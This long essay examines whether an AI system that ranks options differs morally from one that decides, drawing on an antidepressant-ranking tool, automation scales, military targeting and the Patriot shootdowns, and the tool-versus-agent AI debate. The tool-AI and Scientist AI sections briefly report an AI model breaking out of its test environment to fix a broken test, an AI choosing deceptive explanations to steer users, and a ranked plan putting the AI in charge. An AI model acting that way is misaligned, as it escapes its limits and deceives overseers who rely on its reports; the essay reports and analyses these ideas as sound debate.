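# Whether an AI that ranks options for a person differs morally from one that decides

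## What it means for a machine to rank, recommend or decide

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, forecasts or recommended actions but does not carry out the action. Hospitals use such systems to choose treatments, armed forces use them to find targets, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The output is often a ranked recommendation, which lists options from best to worst by the system's score. A person then has to accept one before anything happens. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a machine that ranks options differs, in a way that matters for blame and responsibility, from one that picks an option and acts on it.

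PETRUSHKA, a tool for choosing antidepressants, is a good first case because its designers have published in detail how it works. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) describe roughly the following consultation in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. A doctor and a patient open the tool together. The patient answers questions about age, symptoms and past treatment and, if willing, marks the side effects that would bother them most. The doctor enters other illnesses and medicines, and can exclude drugs that the patient's history rules out. The screen then shows three antidepressants, each with a row of five blue dots for how strongly it is recommended and a breakdown of the likely side effects. Suppose they talk for a minute and the doctor clicks the drug with the strongest rating. The tool shows the drug's name and advice on how to start it, and the doctor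 writes the prescription.

A good deal had already happened by the time the three drugs appeared on the screen, though nobody would say that the software prescribed anything.

### What goes into the list before anyone sees it

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, distinguish a moderator, who turns a problem into a clear question, from a generator, who works out feasible answers, and a decider, who picks one. A person or a machine can fill each role, wholly or in part. In the trial of the PETRUSHKA tool, doctor and patient had to agree on starting an antidepressant before they opened it. People therefore kept the moderator's role, and the software dealt only with which drug to take, not whether to take one.

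The next step is to choose which candidates will be ranked. In very large systems, this step removes most of the options. According to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, the candidate generator in YouTube reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands before any finer scoring starts. PETRUSHKA has a far smaller pool of 16 antidepressants, for which the team obtained patient-level data from 130 double-blind trials. Nortriptyline, desvenlafaxine and levomilnacipran are missing because the team did not get all the trial data it requested from pharmaceutical companies. The list therefore omits nortriptyline even when it would be the best choice for a patient.

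Next the software scores each drug. It predicts how severe this patient's symptoms will be after eight weeks, as a sum of two parts:

*outcome on drug X = outcome on fluoxetine + effect of X relative to fluoxetine*

Fluoxetine (Prozac) is the comparison drug because doctors prescribed it most. The estimate for fluoxetine comes from the health records of 187,757 patients in England who took it, and the estimates of how other drugs compare with it come from the trials. A patient's fluoxetine estimate raises or lowers the estimates for all the drugs together, so only the trial data determine which drug looks most effective for that patient. Similar models estimate the chance that the patient will stop taking a drug and the chance of each of 30 side effects.

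The designers then had to combine effectiveness, staying on the drug, and side effects into a single number between 0 and 1. In the first version, they gave each a weight of one third. The patient's preferences affect only the side-effect third, where they set how much nausea, for example, counts relative to weight gain. A patient who cares far more about getting well than about any side effect cannot express that in the score.

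Weights like these can determine the ranking. In an invented example, drug A scores 0.9 for effectiveness and 0.5 on each of the other two counts, while drug B scores 0.6 for effectiveness and 0.7 on each of the others. If the scores are combined as a weighted sum, a common method in this sort of analysis, B wins with equal weights, 0.67 to 0.63. If effectiveness has a weight of one half and the others a quarter each, A wins, 0.70 to 0.65. The two rankings use the same medical facts but reflect different opinions about what matters. In PETRUSHKA's case, the people whose opinions set the weights are not in the consulting room.

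Video platforms face a cruder version of the problem. Google's *Scoring*, a page from a course for developers, lists click-bait and overly long content as risks to consider when choosing a scoring function. Bellenguez and colleagues give the example of delivery rounds. Software that minimises distance will find a tighter route than a planner working by hand, and the driver loses the slack time once used for rest. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether anyone wanted that. The client may have asked for it, or the analyst may have minimised distance because routing software usually does.

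After scoring the options, the system shows only the top-ranked ones. PETRUSHKA displays three drugs. Google says its own kind of system typically shows about ten items. Such a system may also re-rank items at the end to remove ones the user disliked or to favour fresher ones. The fourth drug may score almost as well as the third, but the three-drug screen doesn't show this. The person will consider an omitted option only if they think of it unaided.

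Placing an item near the top of a list also makes people more likely to click it, an effect known as positional bias. Google suggests correcting for this by scoring every candidate as if it held the top position. More unusually, PETRUSHKA's designers withheld each drug's name until after the selection. This probably stops doctors from choosing a familiar drug out of habit. It also prevents them from using what they know about that drug from experience, except through the exclusions made at the start.

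Finally, the designers settle what happens if nobody responds. With PETRUSHKA nothing happens, and the patient leaves without a prescription.

The ranking changed what patients took. According to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), a report on the randomised trial, the top choices in the group that used the tool were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while doctors in the usual-care group most often prescribed sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. Clinicians were responsible for the prescriptions in both groups. In primary care, 16% of the tool's patients stopped taking their first drug within eight weeks, compared with 28% under usual care; among psychiatrists' patients the difference was not statistically significant. These results suggest that the ranking helped patients, but they don't settle whether it decided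 for them.

### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers had terms for ranking, recommending and deciding by machine long before machine learning was used in clinics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator and a computer divide the work of controlling undersea vehicles remotely, and set out ten levels of automation. Later writers usually condense these levels to something like the first two columns below. The last column adds what happens if the person does nothing.

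| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer has acted |
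| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer has acted |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | The computer has acted |
| 10 | Selects and acts without regard to the person | The computer has acted |

The everyday word "recommends" covers several of these levels. PETRUSHKA narrows sixteen drugs to three, which is level 3, but its dots also mark a favourite, which brings it close to level 4. If a hospital connected the tool to its pharmacy so that the doctor's click sent the order, the system would be at level 5, even though the drugs and their ranking were the same. Strictly speaking, it would also stop being a decision-support system, since the software would now carry out the action. The approval step, where a person must accept a recommendation before anything happens, would remain.

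A veto differs from an approval step when the person doesn't respond. An emergency might call the doctor away just as the list appears. If the system needs the doctor's approval (level 5), the patient waits. If the doctor has only a limited time to veto (level 6), the order goes out, and the record looks the same as if the doctor had read the recommendation and agreed with it. A system with a veto can therefore act on someone's inattention. It may still be the better choice when a missile is seconds away, because an unanswered request for approval may lead to deaths. Designers have to choose whether they would rather risk acting without anyone's agreement or failing to act in time.

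Debates about weapons use the distinction between recommending and deciding to separate decision support systems from autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that such a weapon still counts as autonomous, and not as decision support, when an operator supervises it and can override it, because it does not need the operator's input to function. Their example of a machine that can fall into either category is the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, a human operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category can depend on configuration,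 rules of engagement and command, and not on anything intrinsic to the machine.

Some definitions of human oversight do not distinguish between a person who can veto a system's decisions and one whose approval the system requires. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), takes oversight to mean that at least one person actively monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary, which either person could do.

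A single ladder also doesn't show which stages of the process the machine performs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the process into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. With PETRUSHKA, the patient and the doctor supply the facts of the case, the software does the analysis and most of the selection, and the doctor alone carries out the action. Military decision support can start at an earlier stage. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that filter and flag intelligence, forecast enemy movements or nominate targets, and note that software for prioritising targets influences which potential targets the user sees. An officer may be free to refuse every target on a list but have no independent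 view of what the software left off it.

The scales have come back into use with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to grade risk and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank. The approver comes fourth out of five, close to full autonomy, because an agent at that level asks for approval only in specified risk scenarios. Yet an agent at the lowest level also waits for approval before carrying out any action it proposes. An approval step is therefore a poor guide to how much a machine does alone, unless one also knows how often the step occurs and who chose the occasions. Feng and colleagues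 treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice for developers, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

### Responsibility and the approval step

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it. Blanchard and Bruun observe that the same mistake in a decision-support system does harm only if a human accepts it as true and acts on it. The person is a safeguard only if they are ready to override the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when the output is wrong, weakens this safeguard. A high rate of accepting recommendations may be a symptom of this bias, or the machine may usually be right. Distinguishing the two requires better measures of how much the person contributes.

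Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if the person was able to affect it (the control condition) and able to know what they were doing (the epistemic condition). Suppose the equal weights push an unsuitable drug to the top of the list, and the drug harms a patient. The doctor could have refused it, so the control condition seems to hold, but it is much less clear whether the doctor could have known about the problem. The designers, who knew about the weights, had never met the patient.

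Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems due for a harm but no person meets the conditions for bearing it. Bellenguez and colleagues describe how something similar could arise between analysts, who reason in advance about general cases, and the decision-maker, who knows the exceptions from practice. Neither side deals with some problems because each believes they belong to the other. This looks closer to ordinary negligence than to a true gap, since either side could have asked. Bellenguez and colleagues rule out passing responsibility to the algorithm, because it is neither autonomous in the philosophical sense nor conscious. The demand for meaningful human control, most familiar from the debate on weapons, is partly an attempt to prevent such gaps. It requires that people understand a system well enough, and have enough power over it, to direct its effects and answer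 for them.

There are three views on whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation makes the decision. On the first, recommending and deciding differ in kind, because only the person who accepts an option makes a choice, however strong the advice. On the second, the difference disappears in practice when people nearly always take the top option, because whoever built the ranking has in effect already decided. On the third, the answer depends on the case. A doctor who clicks to approve an option has decided only if the doctor was able to know what mattered about the list and to change the outcome.

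## The view that recommending differs in kind from deciding

The argument that an adviser doesn't decide is much older than software. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) noted that "do this" can be either a command or counsel, and that people confuse the two because the words are the same. On his account, someone who commands gives no reason except their own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons that concern the listener's good.

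### Counsel and command

Hobbes concluded from this that a person who has promised to obey must follow commands but can't be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it is their own. If they promise to follow the advice, he added, it becomes a command. He also held that whoever asks for counsel "is author of it", so a king can't fairly punish his ministers for advice he asked for.

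Hobbes wanted to protect ministers from kings, and he claimed only that whoever asks for advice is its author. People who think recommending differs in kind from deciding go further and argue that if the asker owns the advice, the asker surely owns what they then do with it. On this view, a doctor who opens the antidepressant tool, reads three entries and clicks one has taken advice, and the prescription is the doctor's. A pharmacy robot that dispensed the top-ranked drug by itself would not have advised anyone.

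Hobbes held that counsel becomes a command when the listener has promised to follow it. Similarly, a hospital that orders its doctors to take the software's top option turns a recommendation into a command, even though the screen looks the same. Hobbes would have distrusted some recommendations even without such an order, because he thought a good counsellor must have no interest that conflicts with the listener's and must lay out the reasoning so that the listener can see whether it is true. A shop that lists its most profitable product first has a conflicting interest, and software that shows only a score gives the listener no reasoning to check.

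Hobbes leaves the listener free to ignore advice because the listener is the one who suffers for ignoring good advice. That reason doesn't apply to courts and armies, where somebody else suffers when a judge ignores a sound risk estimate or an officer accepts a bad target. A judge isn't free to disregard good evidence the way a landowner is free to disregard tips about their own land.

A defender can reply that Hobbes's main example was a sovereign, whose mistakes largely harm other people, and that he still made the sovereign the author of the counsel. Danger to others gives the listener a duty to listen carefully, but it doesn't make the adviser the one who chose. This seems right, but it depends on the listener having asked. Many doctors and officials never asked for the software they use. Their employer bought it, which makes the employer a better candidate for Hobbes's author than the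 person who accepts the recommendation. Hobbes also held some advisers responsible. He wrote that someone who advises a fellow subject to break the law is punishable, even if they did it out of ignorance.

### Judgements owed in person

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka 2026) argues that a defendant sentenced by a program loses something even if the sentence is exactly the one an experienced judge would have chosen. A judge has duties to the particular defendant, as a doctor has to a particular patient. One of these is to endorse the judgement for this person, knowing what it will do to their life. Without this, the defendant misses what Susienka, borrowing a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, calls recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. On her account a machine can't give it, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.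 A machine also bases its conclusions on data about other people, so it judges a defendant by things like their postcode.

The loss occurs even when the decision is correct, so it is not a responsibility gap. She thinks the judge loses something too. A judge who has to apply a law to somebody in the room has an occasion to wonder whether it is a good law, and people who hand such decisions over may lose the habit of wondering.

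If Susienka is right, a program that passes sentence differs in kind from one that suggests a sentence, however similar the sentences are. The suggestion leaves the judge able to perform the duty. But she doesn't find this very reassuring, because a judge who only reports the program's output, without making the judgement their own, also fails the defendant. One proposal is that people should review the output and override it when necessary, but she doubts that they would do so often, given the pressure to conform. She cites a 2019 Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warns that such reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to absorb the blame. COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, was supposed to be one input among several, but Susienka notes that courts have frequently relied on it alone.

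One can answer that a judge who rubber-stamps a score has broken a duty. The defendant has somebody to reproach, and the next judge may do better. When a program passes sentence, no judge had that duty. This difference is real even if judges are often lazy, but it disappears if a court gives them only a minute per case, because the institution has then imposed a duty that nobody could perform. The defendant's own preference also matters, and some defendants would surely rather have an accurate machine than a judge who feels the full weight of the decision and gets it wrong. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which.

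### The power to refuse

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't. He said this was partly because he was a poor shot and partly because of the trousers.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, use this story from the philosopher Michael Walzer to argue against autonomous weapons. They grant that such weapons could obey the law of war as well as soldiers do, or better. But the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets without ever obliging them to, so a soldier can hold back out of pity or on a whim. An autonomous weapon that applies the law exactly will attack every lawful target it can, so a war fought with such weapons could constantly involve all the force the law allows.

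This argument is based on choice rather than compassion for a good reason. Soldiers who can feel pity can also feel hatred, and a machine that feels neither might kill fewer civilians. On this view, it matters that the outcome stays open, both for the soldier, who remains more than part of a mechanism, and for the person targeted, who can still hope to be spared.

Shany and Shereshevsky then conclude that the same argument doesn't count against decision-support systems. An officer who defers to a targeting system presumably believes that it is better than people at telling who is a lawful target. Sparing a lawful target is a separate decision that the officer can still make, and deferring is also a choice. For them, the "formal ability to choose" is what counts, however much pressure the officer is under.

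The power to refuse a system's recommendation may seem to offer little protection. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves imagine a system that tells a commander, during heavy fighting, that a residential building contains a weapons cache and no civilians. It is hard to picture many commanders questioning this, and the power to refuse protects nobody if it is never used. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that soldiers have always acted under pressure from superiors and comrades, and that courts still convict them of war crimes. Convicting them would make little sense if pressure took away their power to choose. Shany and Shereshevsky also consider it an open question how far people defer to these systems.

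The reply works against the claim that a soldier under pressure has no choice. It works less well against the worry that Orwell refused to shoot because he saw the man holding up his trousers, since an officer who approves a list of coordinates and scores sees nothing like that. The officer keeps the formal power to refuse, but the designers of the list may have left out the sort of fact that moves people to refuse.

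Engineers might also build a weapon that sometimes shows restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument, though they see little sign that states plan it, and the restraint would still be scripted. They also accept that other considerations could override the argument, above all if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. So even on their account, good enough results could outweigh the difference between recommending and deciding.

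### Errors that need a person to act on them

The safety argument relies only on the point made earlier about weapons, that a recommender's mistake harms nobody until a person acts on it. It doesn't depend on a theory of dignity.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 patients and makes the wrong decision for 20 of them. If it acts alone, it harms those 20. If a doctor has to approve each recommendation and catches half of the errors, 10 patients are harmed. But doctors also override good recommendations. If they do so for 30 of the other 980 patients, and those patients do badly as a result, the total rises to 40, twice as many as when the system acts alone.

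So the argument fails if its defenders count only the errors that people stop. They do better to point to the size of the errors. People's mistakes tend to be scattered, while a flaw in one program can cause the same error wherever the program runs, and some mistakes can't be undone. An approval step that slightly reduces accuracy in ordinary cases may be worth having if it prevents one disaster. This is probably why the argument has appealed most to people who worry about AI far more capable than any used in a clinic.

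### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known proposal of this kind in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on making superhuman AI safe, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent pursuing goals in the world. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but isn't an agent. It scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the user to take it or ask for another.

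Karnofsky described agents and tools as pairs of instructions. The first instruction is the same for both: calculate, from the available data, which action would do most to maximise some quantity. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two instructions in most or all modern software, and so leave out the execution. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone, because its instructions don't tell it to bring anything about.

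*Tools versus agents*, a later forum post, illustrates the view's appeal with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with one plan to kill all humans and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but if the AI only listed the two, a person reading the list would reject that one.

Yudkowsky (2012) argues in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that few plans would be easy for people to judge. The chess computer Deep Blue could tell a player to move a pawn, but the full explanation would be a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as the machine predicts.

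Designers could require the machine to offer only plans that people understand. Yudkowsky thought this created a new problem, because the machine would then have to choose among explanations, and its designers would have to define a good explanation. If a good explanation is one that leads to a good outcome, the machine may choose a falsehood that gets the user to do the right thing. If it is one that leaves the user with accurate expectations, the machine may choose a prediction that comes true because the user hears it. In both cases, the machine influences what the user does by showing the plan.

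Karnofsky's supporters can answer the chess and protein examples by saying that people can test what they don't understand. A laboratory can make the protein and see what it does, and doctors prescribe drugs whose workings are partly unknown because trials have shown that they help. But a good record in tests supports letting the machine act alone about as well as it supports asking for its advice, so it doesn't show what human approval adds. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

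The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, raised a different objection, that people won't stick with tools. If a human accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed, and a competitor without the human wins. Chess players who teamed up with programs used to contribute a lot by picking among the suggested moves. Gwern reports that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move. People who supervise good software lose their skills, and check it less as they come to trust it. Gwern also argues that systems that act will become more intelligent, since they can choose which data to gather and learn from.

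Karnofsky had already answered part of Gwern's argument about competition. He wrote that a programmer who releases an agent to outrun rivals is ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy is security that stops people from doing so. Logic also favours Karnofsky, because competition affects what people are likely to build but doesn't show that recommending is the same as deciding. Gwern's argument in fact depends on the two being different, since otherwise nobody would gain by switching from one to the other.

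One of Gwern's observations casts doubt on the distinction itself. Google Maps only lists routes, but so many drivers follow them that the lists change the traffic and can make it worse. Drivers can then end up in a jam that none of them chose, even though each chose a route.

Developers have since largely done what Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is partly because users want agents and partly because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its engineers want that. The page's example is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. *Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, adds that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider all the resources its user controls, including itself, so the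 plan it ranks highest may be to put the AI in charge.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has tried to rescue the idea by changing how the AI learns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains what it observes and estimates probabilities but has no goals. One part generates theories about the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Researchers could use it to speed up science or build smarter AI more safely. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to do harm.

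Karnofsky's tool differs from an agent in its last step, while Scientist AI differs earlier, in its training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that training never reward the predictor for what happens in the world after people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset that records most text as a claim somebody made, so it is trained to explain a threat in the data, with less pressure to imitate it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the approach as an architectural bet that capability can grow through better theories and predictions, without open-ended agency. The approach directly addresses Yudkowsky's worry about explanations chosen for their effect on the listener, because training never rewards the predictor for such effects.

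Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound, which holds under stated assumptions:

*chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

Before any training, all possible predictors can be sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. In an invented example where R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours such a pattern. So far, both claims rest on argument rather than measurement.

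The bound concerns a machine that systematically misleads people. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Ranking a drug first because somebody chose poor weights is an honest mistake, so the bound doesn't reduce the ordinary worry about ranked recommendations.

Taking away the machine's goals also doesn't guarantee that a person decides. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and repeatedly feeding back the results of each action. When the predictor guards an agent, software can compare the estimated risk with a threshold people set beforehand and block the action without anyone having to see the case. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats the predictor as one component of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls. Scientist AI,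 if it works, makes the machine's contribution more trustworthy without necessarily leaving the decision to a human.

### What the person must be able and willing to do

Every version of the view puts a person between the recommendation and the outcome, but the versions differ in how much they require of that person. Shany and Shereshevsky require only that the person could refuse. On their formal reading, even a clerk who would be fired for departing from the list can refuse. Hobbes would more likely have said that the clerk had received a command.

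For the safety argument to hold, the person must not only be able to refuse but sometimes do so, mainly when the recommendation is wrong, since someone who never refuses stops no errors. Susienka instead requires the person to pay real attention to the case, even when they are going to say yes.

The view can hold even if people rarely refuse a recommendation. A doctor may accept every recommendation for a year because every one was good, as long as they would have rejected a bad one. The view therefore depends on whether the people who use these systems would reject a bad recommendation, even if they haven't yet received one.

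## The view that an accepted ranking is already a decision

If a doctor would accept any recommendation from an AI, good or bad, the doctor has no influence on what patients take. Some critics conclude that recommending and deciding then differ only in name. The people in charge of decision-support systems tend to disagree. In *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, Nadibaidze quotes the director of the agency that runs the Maven Smart System, which highlights possible targets for American forces, as calling it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". The critics would say that this is true only while somebody judges what the tool highlights, and Nadibaidze agrees that a human's presence doesn't guarantee any judgement.

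### The counterfactual argument

The critics' main argument has two premises:

1. If an outcome would have been the same without a person's judgement, that person did not decide it.
2. When a person accepts whatever a system ranks first, the outcome would have been the same without that person's judgement.

It follows that the person didn't decide. Yet something settled on one drug over another, and the ranking is the only remaining candidate. The argument doesn't require the software to have a mind, because the decision can belong to the people who chose the data, the weights and the length of the list.

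Imagine two hospitals, Northside and Southside, that use the same model to prescribe for identical groups of 1,000 patients. At Northside, the software sends each order to the pharmacy after ten minutes unless a doctor vetoes it, and no doctor ever does. At Southside, a doctor must approve each order before it goes to the pharmacy, and the doctors approve every one. The model chooses the wrong drug for 20 patients in each group, and all 20 receive it at both hospitals.

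The moral difference is surprisingly hard to identify. Southside's doctors did something to each patient, while Northside's only let it happen, and many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. By that standard, Southside would be worse, even though it has the stronger safeguard on paper. In either building, the 20 patients could all complain that nobody looked at their case.

A veto and an approval step usually differ when a doctor is called away, but that difference doesn't arise here because the doctors are always present. Southside's record of 1,000 approvals with doctors' names on them counts, if anything, against Southside, because patients and inspectors will take it to mean that somebody checked.

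Southside does have one advantage over Northside. If a more careful doctor joins the staff, they can take as long as they like over each case instead of ten minutes. A critic can grant this and still say that it didn't help the 20 patients. An approval step may be worth keeping because somebody could one day use it to decide, but that doesn't mean anybody is deciding now.

### What the list leaves out

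The argument so far covers only people who don't think about the options. It extends to people who do because the AI also controls the agenda, so they choose from a list it has already shortened.

The antidepressant tool described earlier cuts 16 drugs to three. If the doctor rules nothing out at the start, the software rejects 13 of the 15 drugs the patient won't get, and the doctor and patient reject the other two. Even if they compare the last three carefully, they have done little of the choosing.

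Whoever makes the list has even more power if they know what the chooser likes. Suppose a hospital manager wants doctors to prescribe drug C because it is cheap. The doctors prefer A to B, B to C, and C to D. If the software lists all four, they pick A. If it lists only C and D, they pick C every time, after honest thought and without anyone pressuring them or recommending C.

Some military targeting systems nominate people whose daily patterns of behaviour resemble those of existing suspects. Blanchard and Bruun point out that designers intend targeting systems to give a reduced picture of the battlefield, so a harmful omission can result from a design choice as well as from a fault. The software might, for example, filter out a sign that civilians are nearby.

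Still, a chef decides what is on a restaurant's menu, but nobody says that the chef chose the diner's meal. Agenda control shows that a choice can have more than one author. The list-maker makes the whole choice only in cases like the manager's, where the list-maker knew what the chooser would pick and built the list around it. Agenda control also matters less when people can learn about options elsewhere. Doctors know that drug A exists and can ask why it is missing, but an officer can't ask about a building they have never heard of.

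### The Patriot missile system

The Patriot's manual and auto-fire modes correspond to the two hospitals. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who worked with the system for more than 35 years as an army psychologist, calls these modes semi-automatic and automatic. The semi-automatic mode follows Southside's rule, and the automatic mode follows Northside's, since an operator can still stop the system from firing. An operator can change modes by flipping a switch.

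During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, in two of the system's eleven engagements. On 24 March the software mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly also failed, as it often had in exercises. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the battery was in the mode that requires human approval. The operator accepted the software's identification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. An army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

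Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at whatever the system classifies as a threat. An interceptor launched at the false track hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

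If Scharre is right about the modes, the Tornado's crew were killed while the system was in the mode where a person decides, and the F-18's pilot while it was in the mode where the machine decides. (Hawley's account is less clear about the Tornado.) In both cases, none of the system's operators questioned the false identification. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", and complains that the official requirement for "positive human control" can mean little more than having someone present at the console. Blanchard and Bruun similarly warn that decision support in general can effectively become an autonomous weapon when operators passively approve what it recommends.

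The second shootdown also shows that a person can affect an outcome without deciding it. The F-18 would not have been shot down without the tactical director's order, but the director did not decide to fire at anything. The first premise, that a person must make a difference in order to decide, could still be true. But critics can't identify the real decider just by finding whoever made the difference.

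Proponents of this view might instead look at how the system was designed. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used it and the contractors who wrote its software. Hawley reports that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, but it got the automatic mode partly because the mode was available. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight of any such system are largely fixed once it is in the field. If so, some of what looks like the crew's decision was made years earlier by the people who built the system.

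The Patriot also provides evidence against the critics, because it suggests that a crew can fail to exercise any judgement over a particular shot and still decide when to stop firing. Scharre thinks the crews prevented something much worse by halting the system once they saw it was going wrong, since a Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft. By Hawley's account, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission after the second incident, and they launched nothing more in that campaign.

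Sometimes people do refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought it absurd that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre adds that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a different report. But Petrov's own role was not a formality, since he rejected the system's warning.

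### Advice that replaces judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority helps describe what is missing when somebody simply accepts a recommendation. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. Part of his answer concerns how an authority's decision affects the reasoning of the people under it. Advice usually gives a person one more reason to weigh, but Raz writes, in a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, that an authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends".

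Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator where their fence should go. The arbitrator rules after looking at the old maps and the position of the drains. If one neighbour then weighs the ruling against the maps and the drains, they haven't really accepted the arbitration. They are also counting the maps twice, because the ruling already takes them into account.

It is easy to treat a well-made ranking the same way. The antidepressant tool's score already includes each drug's effectiveness, so a doctor who favors a drug because it is ranked first and because it is effective has counted its effectiveness twice. The doctor can avoid this by working through the case alone and then comparing results, but it is quicker to let the ranking replace their own weighing. In Raz's terms, that is how people treat an authority, so the doctor is obeying even without an order. Hobbes would have required a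 promise to obey, but on this account a change in the listener's reasoning is enough.

The software does not need a right to be obeyed for its ranking to function as a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state is a de facto authority, roughly, when its subjects generally obey it because many of them believe it has real authority, whether or not it does. A ranking can gain a similar standing on a hospital ward if everyone assumes that somebody else has checked it.

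However, soldiers who obey unlawful orders can still be responsible for what they do. And a ranking can replace only the reasons that went into it. A doctor may know that a patient has trouble remembering to take tablets, or cares only about getting well. The ranking leaves such things out, so the doctor can weigh them against it without counting any reason twice. Raz's account therefore supports the critics only in the case of doctors who have stopped looking for reasons that the ranking leaves out.

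### Blame without control

Some critics go further and argue that having a machine recommend can be worse than letting it act, because the person who approves takes the blame without having had control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Karen Yeung later applied the term to people who review a program's output.

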